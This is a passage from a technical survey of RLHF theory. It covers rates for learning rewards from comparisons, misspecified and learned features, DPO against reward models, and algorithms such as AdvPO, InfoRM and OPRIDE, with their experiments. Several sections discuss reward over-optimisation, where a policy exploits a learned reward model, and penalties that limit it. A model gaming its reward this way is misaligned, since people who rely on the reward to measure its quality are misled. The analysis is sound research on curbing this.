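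The bound in the last row is looser than necessary. When the learner picks the wrong response, its loss is at most the error in that response's reward plus the error in the best response's reward. On average, this sum is at most $\sqrt2$ times the root mean squared error, as Luo and colleagues measure it, so the average loss has a rate of $N^{-1/24}$ without any margin condition. The margin condition therefore improves the rate only if $\alpha$ is above $\tfrac12$.

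Even the best-case rate in the table may be slower than necessary, because the proof controls the likelihood of every network in the class at once. In ordinary regression, the best possible exponent for the squared error in estimating a function with this smoothness is twice as large. If the same rate held for comparisons, halving the bound in the best case would take 64 times as much data, which is still 16 times the increase needed for a linear reward model.

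The rate is so sensitive to $d$ because a smooth function can vary independently in different parts of the input space, and the number of parts grows exponentially with the dimension. If the inputs were the 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B's hidden state, with $\beta=2$ and $\alpha$ close to 1, halving the bound would take about $10^{617}$ times as much data. More smoothness helps a great deal, and with 20 inputs and $\beta=20$ the factor is only 8. Learning might also be easier if prompts lie near a surface of much lower dimension, but this theorem assumes that they spread over the whole space.

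The networks in the theorem are also unlike those engineers train. For $\beta=2$, 20 inputs and a million comparisons, the formulas give a width of 8.2 million and a depth of about 717,000 layers. The learner must then find the network with the highest likelihood, although the loss isn't convex.

Luo and colleagues tested networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on a problem with 10 inputs, two responses and 16,384 training comparisons. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, in line with the trade-off in the theory, but a wide range of sizes came close to the minimum. So in this small problem, the learner didn't need to know the smoothness in advance to choose a good network.

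They also replaced the preference probabilities for 10% to 80% of the training pairs with random values between 40% and 60%. Regret rose with the share of ambiguous pairs and varied more between runs. This shows that clear labels help, but it doesn't test the margin condition directly, because that condition concerns how often the true rewards are nearly tied, and the experiment changed only the labels.

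## What happens when the features are wrong or are learned?

The theorems about linear rewards assume that the feature map is correct and fixed. If the features are slightly wrong, the learner's loss can be much larger than the error in the features. If the features change during training, the linear formula can badly understate the learner's uncertainty.

### Rewards that are almost linear

Suppose some weight vector $w^\star$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward for every prompt and response:

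$$|r(x,a)-\langle w^\star,\phi(x,a)\rangle|\le\varepsilon.$$

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, showed that a learner with plenty of data can still lose far more than $\varepsilon$ or $2\varepsilon$. They consider tasks of $H$ steps with a total reward between 0 and 1, and $d$ features that approximate the action values of every policy. If the approximation error is of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, the number of trajectories needed to find a near-optimal policy can grow exponentially with $H$. With 100 steps and 4,096 features, $\sqrt{H/d}$ is about 0.16.

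Du and colleagues' result holds even if transitions are deterministic and the learner knows them, as in text generation. They attribute the difficulty to a distribution mismatch, because the learner doesn't know in advance where its predictions need to be accurate.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, adapted the argument to a single choice among $K$ responses. A high-dimensional space can hold a huge number of unit feature vectors that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Suppose one response has reward $\delta$ and the rest have reward zero. If we set the weights to $\delta$ times the good response's feature vector, the linear model predicts that response's reward exactly. Its error on the others is at most $\varepsilon$ if no two feature vectors have an inner product above $\varepsilon/\delta$ in absolute value.

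These rewards are almost linear, but the learner again faces a search for the one good response, which takes about half the responses on average even without noise. To guarantee a loss below $\delta$, it can therefore need at least

$$\frac12\exp\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac\varepsilon\delta\Big)^2\right)$$

tries. With 4,096 features, this is about $2\times10^{55}$ for $\delta=2\varepsilon$, 390 million for $\delta=5\varepsilon$ and only 84 for $\delta=10\varepsilon$. With 50 features, it is about 2 even for $\delta=2\varepsilon$, so this obstacle matters only when there are many features.

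A learner that accepts a larger loss can try far fewer responses. Lattimore and colleagues show that trying about $4d\log\log d$ well-chosen responses guarantees a loss of no more than about $2\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$. For 50 features and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that means about 290 responses and a loss of at most 0.22.

The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because errors in the features don't average out as noise does. Let $\rho(a)$ be the weight that the least-squares fit gives to response $a$, let $e(a)$ be the part of its reward that the linear model misses, and let $G=\sum_a\rho(a)\phi(a)\phi(a)^\top$. For any response $b$, the missed parts change the prediction by

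$$\sum_a\rho(a)\,e(a)\,\phi(b)^\top G^{-1}\phi(a)\ \le\ \varepsilon\sqrt{\phi(b)^\top G^{-1}\phi(b)}.$$

The best choice of $\rho$ keeps the square root to at most $\sqrt d$ for every $b$, by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from experimental design. A choice that uses few responses keeps it to at most $\sqrt{2d}$.

Predicting rewards is easier than searching for the best response. If the test responses come from the same distribution as the training data, the average squared error is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$, and the approximation error isn't multiplied by $d$. A reward model can therefore predict well on held-out data even when the response it scores highest is a poor one.

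Misspecification also puts a floor under the average regret. For numerical rewards, Lattimore and colleagues obtain regret of order

$$\sqrt{dT\log(KT)}+\varepsilon T\sqrt d\,\log T.$$

Ignoring logarithms, the second term overtakes the first after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is 10,000 rounds when $\varepsilon=0.01$. A standard optimistic algorithm can fail when the prompt changes from round to round. Widening its exploration bonus corrects this, but the learner has to know $\varepsilon$.

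### What carries over to comparisons

The lower bounds also apply to comparisons, because comparisons are never easier to learn from than exact rewards. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) notes that the hard examples behind these bounds are bandit problems, so they don't depend on long trajectories. Each comparison covers two responses, so the learner needs at least $K/4$ comparisons for a 50% chance of including the one good response among $K$.

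Comparisons have one advantage. If the features miss something that affects every response to a prompt equally, the error cancels.

For an upper bound, we can return to the proof for logistic regression. At $w^\star$, each predicted reward difference is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$. The logistic curve has a slope of at most $1/4$, so the predicted probability is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/2$. This adds at most $\varepsilon/2$ to the length of the gradient, which the proof then multiplies by $2/\gamma$. With unlimited data, the error for a pair with feature difference $v$ therefore satisfies

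$$|\langle\hat w-w^\star,v\rangle|\ \le\ \frac\varepsilon\gamma\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

If the learner can choose the mixture of comparisons, it can keep the square root at or below $\sqrt d$ for every pair, again by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem. The greedy policy then loses at most $\varepsilon(2+\sqrt d/\gamma)$. With $d=50$ features, $\gamma=0.197$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this bound is 0.38.

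With fixed data, the square root can be much larger. Take one feature and three responses.

| Response | Feature | True reward | Prediction with $w=-1$ | Prediction with $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $0.1$ | $0$ | $-0.1$ | $0.1$ |
| $b$ | $0$ | $-0.1$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $c$ | $1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $1$ |

A weight of $-1$ predicts every reward to within 0.1. But if people compare only $a$ with $b$, the learner estimates a weight of 1, because 0.1 more of the feature goes with 0.1 more reward. It then picks $c$ and loses 1, however many comparisons it has.

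*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) states a bound on the suboptimality of RLHF in which misspecification adds only $2\varepsilon$ to a statistical term and the effect of the KL penalty. In this example, with unlimited data and a negligible penalty, the bound would be about 0.2. The paper derives it from its theorem for realizable rewards, in which maximum likelihood recovers the true weights. But under misspecification, maximum likelihood needn't converge to the weight vector closest to the true reward.

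### The best fit depends on the questions

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what the estimate converges to instead. DPO finds the reward in its class that minimises

$$\sum_{x,a,a'}n_{x,a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{r^\star}(a\text{ beats }a'\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_r(a\text{ beats }a'\mid x)\big),$$

where $n_{x,a,a'}$ is the number of times people compared the pair. An ordinary reward model minimises the same sum over its own class. If the class contains the true reward, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't affect the solution. Otherwise, the best fit depends on which pairs people compared most often.

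In one example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, which makes its implicit reward linear in one feature, with values $1$, $-1$ and $0$ on these responses.

| Comparisons in the data | Fitted weight | Predicted order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all between responses 1 and 3 | $1$ | 1, 3, 2 |
| Almost all between responses 1 and 2 | $-0.5$ | 2, 3, 1 |
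| Almost all between responses 2 and 3 | $-2$ | 2, 3, 1 |
| All three pairs equally often | $-0.43$ | 2, 3, 1 |

None of these orders is correct, but three of them put the best response first. The best response falls to last place once comparisons of 1 and 3 exceed about 65% of the data, if the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. With a fitted weight of 1 and a KL penalty of strength $\kappa=1$, a policy that starts out uniform ends with an average reward of 1.85, down from 2.

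Pessimism doesn't solve this problem, because as data accumulate in the same proportions, the confidence ellipsoid shrinks around the best fit for those proportions, even if that fit ranks the responses in the wrong order.

### When the reward class or the policy class is wrong

RLHF with a separate reward model uses two classes of functions, one for rewards and one for policies. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare this method with DPO when either class may be wrong. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and include the KL penalty in the objective.

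| | Policy class contains the best policy | Policy class lacks the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class contains the true reward | Both methods find the best policy | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| Reward class lacks the true reward | DPO does at least as well as RLHF | Either can do better |

If only the reward class is wrong, RLHF optimizes the policy for a faulty reward, while DPO avoids this problem by fitting the policy directly to the preferences. If only the policy class is wrong, RLHF learns the true reward and finds the best policy in the class. DPO finds the policy whose implicit reward best predicts the labels, which may not be the policy with the highest value. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't always close this gap, even with a sampling method designed to align DPO's objective with the true one.

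If both classes are wrong but represent the same reward differences, the two methods give equally good policies. In that case, DPO with newly collected comparisons can do better than either, because it can concentrate on responses the current policy produces.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy class is more likely to be wrong than a reward class of the same size, because a policy has to choose each word according to the rewards of everything the reference policy might generate afterwards, while a reward model only has to score a finished response.

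This can also make DPO need more data. In a task with two-word responses where only $k$ of $d$ reward weights are nonzero, they prove that a reward model can have squared error of order $k\log d/n$, while DPO can't improve on $d/n$. They cite Yao and colleagues, who found that a reward model with frozen features needed only 4.2% to 7.5% of its weights. With 4,096 features, the reward model's error would then be about 1.6 to 2.9 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants.

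However, this estimator limits the number of nonzero weights directly, which is hard to do efficiently. The efficient alternative has an error bound of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least of order $d^2$, and in that range it is smaller than the efficient method's bound, so the theorem doesn't show that the efficient method has an advantage over DPO.

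In experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), Shi and colleagues weakened the reward model by training only its last block and its linear head. RLHF then did worse than online DPO. RLHF did better than online DPO when they instead used an accurate reward model and froze the first half of the policy's blocks. Both results match the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of freezing layers, because the accurate reward model was the same model that defined the true reward, while the weak one learned from labels in an existing data set.

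### When training changes the features

For a trained network, we could compute the feature-difference matrix $\Sigma$ from the final hidden states and apply the linear formula for uncertainty. This has three problems.

The noise bound assumes that the $d$-dimensional space doesn't depend on the labels. Training a network's features on the labels can produce a space that contains more of the noise. If training selects the best-fitting of a million unrelated features, the noise contributes about 25 times as much to the squared error as it would for one feature chosen in advance, so an interval that ignores the selection is about five times too narrow.

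When the features are learned, the weights also lose their fixed meaning. If training doubles every feature and halves every weight, the rewards stay the same, but the weight vector moves away from its old value. A weight vector that is correct for the initial features may be wrong for the final ones.

The most serious problem arises when training removes a feature. In the earlier example, no compared pair differed in whether an answer cited a source, and the uncertainty about citations stayed large because the features were fixed. Suppose instead that the network stops representing citations because they don't help it predict the labels. Two answers that differ only in citations then get the same hidden state, so $v=0$. The estimated difference in their rewards is zero, and the formula gives zero uncertainty about it, even though no comparison has tested whether citations matter.

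Zhu and colleagues note that $\phi$ may change slowly during practical fine-tuning, and list how to construct a valid confidence bound in that case among their open problems. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) use the same linear bound for a policy that must also meet a minimum standard for a second group of people. They allow the feature map to be a frozen neural encoder, but warn that the bound "does not automatically apply to jointly trained or overparameterized neural reward models". They add that fitting a linear head doesn't show that the true reward is linear in the encoder's features.

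### An error that more data doesn't remove

One response to these problems is to treat the whole network as a nonlinear function of all its parameters instead of separating features from weights. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for this nonlinear case, but its terms with $\alpha_2$, the limit on the reward's second derivative, remain no matter how many comparisons the learner has.

Even slight curvature makes these terms large. If $B$, the gradient limit $\alpha_1$ and the largest reward all equal 1, then $\gamma$ is about 0.105. With $\alpha_2=0.1$ and the unspecified constant set to 1, the bound never falls below 1.03, while two allowed parameter vectors can be at most 2 apart. Lowering that minimum to 0.1 would require $\alpha_2$ below 0.001.

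They come from the extra part of the Hessian, an average of prediction errors multiplied by second derivatives. At the true parameters, the errors are pure noise, so the average shrinks as data accumulate. Zhu and colleagues also need a bound at other parameters, where the errors can be systematic. They therefore bound the average by the largest value the second derivative allows, which doesn't shrink with more data.

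Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separate these two cases. At the true parameters, they bound the average by a quantity that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Elsewhere, they assume that the second derivatives change gradually, so the remaining part is at most proportional to the distance from the true parameters. If $E$ is the estimation error, measured by a feature-difference matrix in which gradients replace features, they obtain

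$$a_2E^2-a_1E+a_0\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $a_0$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, $a_1$ approaches a positive constant, and $a_2$ measures the nonlinearity.

This inequality implies that the error $E$ is either below the smaller root, which tends to zero as data accumulate, or above the larger root, which doesn't. To rule out large errors, Chen and colleagues assume that all allowed parameters lie in a sufficiently small ball. The estimate then converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ if the ball contains the true parameters and the comparisons cover every direction in parameter space.

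### How small is the ball?

The permitted radius shrinks quickly as the number of parameters grows. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the gradient matrix. If no reward gradient is longer than 1, the eigenvalues add up to at most 4, so $\alpha$ is at most $4/d$. Putting this into the condition of Chen and colleagues gives, for large $n$ and without regularisation,

$$B\ <\ \frac{1}{2\,d^{5/2}(c_1+2c_2)},$$

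where $c_1$ limits the entries of the matrix of second derivatives and $c_2$ limits how fast they change. If both are 0.1, the radius must be below 0.000026 for 84 parameters and below about $4\times10^{-25}$ for seven billion. These are necessary conditions, and the theorem can require an even smaller ball. Measuring the parameters from a pre-trained model, so that the ball limits how far fine-tuning moves them, would not make these radii realistic.

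The requirement that comparisons cover every direction is even harder to meet. Each comparison gives one gradient, so a model with seven billion parameters needs at least seven billion comparisons. For many networks, no number of comparisons is enough. In the earlier two-weight network, whose reward was $w_1w_2$ times a feature, every gradient at $(1,1)$ is a multiple of $(1,1)$. The data contain no information about the direction $(1,-1)$, so $\alpha=0$ and the theorem gives no bound.

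Language models also have parameters that can change without affecting the output. Their attention layers multiply a query vector by a key vector to determine which earlier words to use. In a standard attention layer, doubling the weights that produce the queries and halving those that produce the keys leaves every output the same. The individual parameters therefore can't be identified, although the rewards they produce might be.

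In practice the learner doesn't know the true parameters, so it can't compute a matrix of gradients at them. Chen and colleagues give a second theorem that takes the gradients at the learned parameters instead. Because the learned features depend on the labels, they first bound the noise at the true parameters in ordinary distance, which doesn't involve those features. They then convert the bound using the smallest eigenvalue of the new matrix. This makes the noise term much larger. With 84 parameters and $\delta=0.05$, it is at least 30 times the corresponding term in their first theorem. The second theorem still requires the conditions on coverage and the size of the ball.

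The second theorem is a reason to collect comparisons that raise the smallest eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, with a small network of 84 parameters. A reward model trained on 100 comparisons predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen samples raised this to 77.4%, while adding 50 chosen by their method instead raised it to 96.4%. The test covers only one task, and the labels were simulated using the task's own reward function.

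### Features shared by many people

Learning features is easier if many people share them. Suppose each response is described by a vector $s$ of $p$ numbers, and person $j$'s reward is

$$r_j=\langle w_j,\,Ms\rangle.$$

The matrix $M$ turns the $p$ numbers into $k$ features that everyone shares, and the weights $w_j$ describe person $j$'s taste. With 4,096 numbers and 1,000 people, fitting everyone separately requires about 4.1 million weights. Using 50 shared features reduces the total to about 255,000, including the entries of $M$. Once $M$ is known, fitting a new person requires only 50 weights.

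One person's comparisons can't determine $M$, because they depend only on the product $M^\top w_j$. But if people's weight vectors span all $k$ dimensions, these products span the same space as the rows of $M$. With unlimited comparisons that cover every direction of $s$, the learner can then recover the shared features up to an invertible linear transformation, which leaves the set of rewards linear in those features unchanged. If everyone has the same taste, the data determine only one combination of features, however many people take part.

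The model therefore requires people to care about the same features and differ only in their weights. A new person's reward is misspecified if they care about something that $M$ omits, or if $M$ is estimated with error. With 50 features and the earlier value of $\gamma$, an error of 0.01 in the best available reward could lead to a loss of up to 0.38, even with well-chosen comparisons.

If a deep network replaces $M$, the shared part may have billions of weights. Sharing divides the work of learning them among many people but doesn't reduce the total. The spanning argument also no longer applies directly, because it relies on $M$ being linear.

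### How hidden states affect generalisation

Even when no confidence bound applies, the features still determine how a reward model generalises. Consider a reward model with frozen hidden states and a trainable linear head. A gradient step on a pair with hidden-state difference $z$ changes the reward difference of another pair, $v$, in proportion to

$$\big(y-\sigma(\langle w,z\rangle)\big)\,\langle z,v\rangle.$$

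If $z$ and $v$ point in similar directions, training on one pair also shifts the model's prediction for the other, even if the pairs share no words. For example, if two politely worded refusals have similar hidden states, a preference for one carries over to the other.

DPO's implicit reward may not generalize between responses with similar meanings. Suppose each response is a single word and the policy's score for word $a$ is $\langle u_a,h(x)\rangle$, where $h(x)$ is the frozen hidden state of the prompt and $u_a$ is a trainable vector for that word. The implicit reward difference between $a$ and $b$ is $\kappa\langle u_a-u_b,h(x)\rangle$ plus a term fixed by the reference policy. Training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" changes only the vectors for those two words, so it doesn't affect the reward difference between "sure" and "never", even though "sure" is similar in meaning to "yes"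 and "never" to "no".

In a full language model, training also changes the hidden states, and longer responses often share words, so the contrast is less sharp. According to Shi and colleagues, Razin and colleagues (2025) analysed a model with a matrix of word vectors of this kind, and found in experiments on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models that DPO learned the reward less well than a separate reward model did.

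Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern. They trained a separate reward model and a DPO policy, both starting from the same GPT-2 model, on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer. With fewer comparisons, the reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did. This result fits both the explanation based on word vectors and their argument that a policy has a more complicated function to learn, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

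## Do algorithms derived from the theory work in practice?

Algorithms based on the linear and eluder theorems have improved language models, simulated robots and game-playing agents. But to use them with deep networks, researchers train the features, tune the size of the confidence set by trial and error, or replace it with something that takes less compute. Good results show that the algorithm is useful, but the theorem behind it may not apply to the network.

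### A penalty from the last layer

When a policy trains against a learned reward for long enough, the learned reward often keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This is called reward over-optimisation, and pessimism is the theory's remedy for it. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply pessimism to reward models built on LLaMA 7B. They first train the whole reward model in the usual way. Then they treat its last hidden state, $e(x,a)$, as a fixed feature vector and define the uncertainty of a response as

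$$U(x,a)=b\sqrt{e(x,a)^\top M^{-1}e(x,a)},\qquad M=\lambda I+\sum_i\big[e(x_i,a_i)e(x_i,a_i)^\top+e(x_i,b_i)e(x_i,b_i)^\top\big].$$

Their algorithm, AdvPO, penalises the policy as a whole. Let $g$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of a set of reference responses, such as answers that people preferred. The worst weight vector in the ellipsoid is

$$\hat w-\frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}}.$$

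AdvPO updates this vector as the policy changes and uses it to score each response, so ordinary reinforcement learning code can handle a penalty that depends on the whole policy.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences from two datasets, one of assistant dialogues and one of Reddit post summaries. The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same kind of reward model. They compared responses to 200 dialogue prompts and 100 posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where it declared a tie or its two judgments disagreed.

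| Comparison | Dialogues: win / tie / lose (%) | Summaries: win / tie / lose (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response, against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| AdvPO against penalty on each response | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

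The third row is the best test of the uncertainty penalty, because both methods use reference responses. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time for the dialogues, 12% for the summaries, and 1% for both datasets together. So the penalty probably helps, although this calculation leaves out variation between training runs.

Much of AdvPO's large gain over PPO on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. The gap shrinks from 57 percentage points to 16 when PPO also uses them. For a fixed reward, subtracting the reward of a reference response can't change which policy is best, but it may make training more stable.

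The theory also predicts that penalizing the whole policy is less conservative than penalizing each response. AdvPO, which penalizes the whole policy, beat the per-response version, but only AdvPO used reference responses. On the summaries, AdvPO beat a version of itself without references by 57 points and the per-response penalty by only 37. This suggests that, without references, the whole-policy penalty may have been worse than the per-response penalty on that dataset.

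### Where the penalty departs from the theorem

Zhang and colleagues' theorem assumes an infinitely wide network, so that the tangent features give an accurate linear approximation. Even then, the error bound contains a constant that accounts for changes in the features and doesn't shrink with more data. AdvPO leaves this constant out.

It also uses a much smaller confidence set than the linear theory supports. For 4,096 features and 95% confidence, the earlier lemma gives a squared radius of about 69,000, even with the most favourable curvature constant. Zhang and colleagues choose a squared radius $b^2$ of 1, 5, 10 or 15, which makes the penalty at least 68 times smaller. They pick the value that keeps uncertainty stable late in training and gives the highest reward on validation prompts. They explain that a set large enough to almost certainly contain the true weights can make the policy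 too pessimistic to improve.

A more basic problem is that $M$ adds up the features of individual responses, but comparisons give information only about differences between features. Comparing the earlier pair of responses, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, gives no information about the first weight. Yet after $n$ such comparisons, the formula gives the first response an uncertainty of only about $b/\sqrt n$. The proof's bound on the error in the weights fails here for the same reason.

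For example, if both answers in every compared pair cite a source, citations count as a well-measured feature under $M$. A policy that stops citing sources then receives almost no penalty, although nobody has compared an answer with citations to one without. Subtracting reference responses doesn't correct this, because it leaves $M$ unchanged. Replacing $M$ with the feature-difference matrix would correct it.

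### Does last-layer uncertainty predict reward errors?

To check the uncertainty estimate directly, Zhang and colleagues treated a reward model with 13 billion parameters as the true reward and drew labels from it with the Bradley-Terry model. They mislabelled 30% of the pairs at random and trained a LLaMA 7B reward model on the result. They then ran PPO for 1,500 steps, recording new responses every ten steps. They left out the KL penalty because omitting it encourages over-optimisation.

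On both datasets, the last-layer uncertainty rose as the gap between the learned and gold rewards grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, roughly the same total size, did worse. On the summaries, the disagreement among its models didn't rise steadily with the gap, and adding two more models didn't help.

This is useful evidence because the responses came from a policy that was exploiting the reward model. However, both quantities tend to increase during training, so any measure of how far the policy has moved would show some correlation. The results between steps 100 and 500 on the summaries suggest that the last-layer estimate does more than track this movement. The learned and gold rewards stayed close over those steps, and the last-layer uncertainty stayed low, while the uncertainty that a Gaussian process estimated from the same features rose substantially.

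The theorem gives an interval that contains the true reward with a stated probability, so even a perfect correlation would not confirm it. Testing this would require counting how often the gold reward difference between two responses falls inside the interval. A penalty that fails this test can still be useful if it is larger for unreliable responses than for reliable ones and someone tunes its size.

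*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports a less favourable result for standard reward models. In a plot of features from one such model, based on Llama 2 7B, the outliers didn't reliably match the responses that GPT-4 flagged as exploiting the reward. GPT-4 looked for severe repetition, excessive caution and answers that strayed from the question. Both findings can be true because Zhang and colleagues looked at how uncertainty and error change together over training, while the plot shows individual responses and reduces their features to two dimensions, which distorts distances.

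### Penalising unusual features

The same paper gives a method, InfoRM, that trains the features for this use. An encoder compresses each prompt and response into 128 or 256 numbers, and training penalizes information that doesn't help predict preferences. In this compressed space, the responses that GPT-4 flagged did stand out, across four language models and 15 datasets.

The penalty, called IBL, is the distance

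$$\sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top S^{-1}(s-\mu)},$$

where $s$ is the response's compressed feature vector, and $\mu$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the features of responses from the model before RLHF. The table gives the share of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won minus the share it lost, in percentage points, with GPT-4 as the judge. Both opponents also use InfoRM, so the comparisons isolate the penalty.

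| Language model | No penalty, helpfulness prompts | No penalty, harmlessness prompts | KL penalty, helpfulness prompts | KL penalty, harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.0 | 22.9 | 44.0 | 5.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1 | 21.7 | 34.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 15.2 | 34.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 25.7 | 45.6 | 6.0 |

The IBL penalty helped most on harmlessness prompts, where the policy exploited the reward model more when there was no penalty. A KL penalty was nearly as good on those prompts but much worse on helpfulness prompts. When training used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, IBL's lead over no penalty fell to 2.3 points for helpfulness and 8.7 for harmlessness.

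The appendix derives IBL from pessimism, assuming the reward is linear in the output of a fixed encoder. In the experiments, the encoder is trained on the comparisons, and a small nonlinear network maps its output to a reward. The derivation would have other gaps even if both assumptions held.

The first error is that the derivation replaces the feature-difference matrix with twice the covariance of the original model's responses. This would be correct if the two responses in a pair had independent features, but they answer the same prompt, so their features can be correlated. If the prompt accounts for a share $\rho$ of the variance in some direction, the variance of the difference is only $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of a single response. With $\rho=0.9$, the true uncertainty in that direction is about 3.2 times what the formula gives. Since $\rho$ can differ between directions, no single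 penalty strength can correct the error.

The derivation also equates the worst case for the whole policy with the average of the worst cases for each response, although the average is generally more pessimistic.

Finally, the strength of IBL's penalty is fixed, chosen from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. In the linear theory, the penalty shrinks as people make more comparisons, but IBL's would still discourage an unusual kind of response after thousands of comparisons had shown that people like it. IBL's penalty behaves more like a KL penalty in feature space than like a measure of what the comparisons leave unknown. The experiments are good evidence that staying close to familiar features limits over-optimisation, but this could be true whether or not the reward is linear.

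### Choosing ten comparisons

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses eluder theory to choose which comparisons to request. The learner has many recorded trajectories without rewards and can request a few comparisons. It learns a reward from the answers, scores the recordings with it, and trains a policy on them without collecting new trajectories.

In the algorithm they analyse, the learner keeps a confidence set of functions that give each trajectory a total reward. For each function in the set, it finds the best policy according to a pessimistic estimate of value. From these candidates, it picks the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, runs both and asks which trajectory is better. With $m$ recordings and $K$ comparisons, the expected suboptimality is of order

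$$H\sqrt{\frac{C\log(m\,N_QN_\Pi)}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{H\,\dim_E\,\log(KN_R)}{\gamma K}}.$$

Here $C$ is a coverage coefficient, $\gamma$ is the curvature constant, and $N_Q$, $N_\Pi$ and $N_R$ are the numbers of candidate value functions, policies and reward differences. The effective horizon $H$ is $1/(1-\text{discount factor})$, where the discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one. The first term comes from the limited number of recordings, and the second from the limited number of comparisons.

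The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so $H=100$, and in most of them the learner gets ten comparisons. With an eluder dimension of 50, a million candidates and the most favourable $\gamma$, the second term is about 180, ignoring constants. That exceeds 100, the most a policy can lose if each step's reward is at most 1. Lowering the second term to 10 would take about 4,400 comparisons, so the theorem can't explain good results with ten.

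The practical algorithm, OPRIDE, differs from the analysed one in several ways. It replaces the confidence set with two reward networks that share every layer except the last, and trains a value function for each, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It then asks about the two recorded segments, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, that maximise

$$\Big|\big(V_1(\tau)-V_2(\tau)\big)-\big(V_1(\tau')-V_2(\tau')\big)\Big|.$$

OPRIDE compares existing recordings instead of running policies, and it doesn't build a set of candidate policies. Yang and colleagues give a second bound for comparing existing recordings, with an extra term for how well the recordings cover the best policy. To reduce the effect of errors in the learned reward, OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7 on the 30% of data where the value estimates vary most, a step the theorem doesn't include.

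The idea that carries over from the theory is to ask only about uncertainty that could affect the choice of policy. Suppose two actions end the task immediately and have unknown rewards between $-1$ and 1, while two others lead to states with high rewards. A learner that looks for disagreement about rewards would compare the first two, although the best policy uses neither. The other two actions have higher values under all the value functions, so OPRIDE doesn't compare the first two. MaxInP similarly avoids such comparisons by discarding responses that can't be the best.

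### What ten comparisons achieve

Yang and colleagues tested OPRIDE on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with labels from a simulated teacher. After ten comparisons, OPRIDE's average normalised score over 24 tasks was 61.3. The strongest baseline, IDRL, which uses a more complicated estimate of information gain, averaged 52.5. OPRL, which picks pairs on which several reward models disagree, averaged 32.9. On six maze-navigation tasks, OPRIDE averaged 56.8, IDRL 52.8 and OPRL 27.1.

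A narrower comparison on seven Meta-World tasks keeps the change to the discount factor and varies only the choice of pairs.

| How the learner chooses pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 58.1 |
| Disagreement about rewards | 56.8 |
| Disagreement about values (OPRIDE) | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement about rewards worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing them by disagreement about values worked much better, although two of the seven tasks account for about two-thirds of its advantage over random choice. On the other five, it averaged 85.4, compared with 72.8 for random choice. This supports focusing on what matters for the policy, but it doesn't test the eluder bound, because an algorithm could have the same focus without any such bound.

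The recordings also contribute to the scores. Yang and colleagues ran the same offline learning algorithm with every reward set to zero, so that it received no information about preferences. Across seven tasks, this averaged 36.7, while OPRIDE averaged 60.2. On the object-pushing task, zero rewards scored 57.5 and OPRIDE scored 59.1. OPRL averaged 12.2 across the seven tasks, so learning a reward from ten badly chosen comparisons can be worse than setting every reward to zero.

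It is less clear how much the lower discount factor helps. In one table, it does much better than penalising the rewards directly, the approach that the theory of pessimism would suggest. But the seven scores for penalised rewards are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for a different method with randomly chosen pairs, so the comparison seems to change the choice of pairs as well as the penalty.

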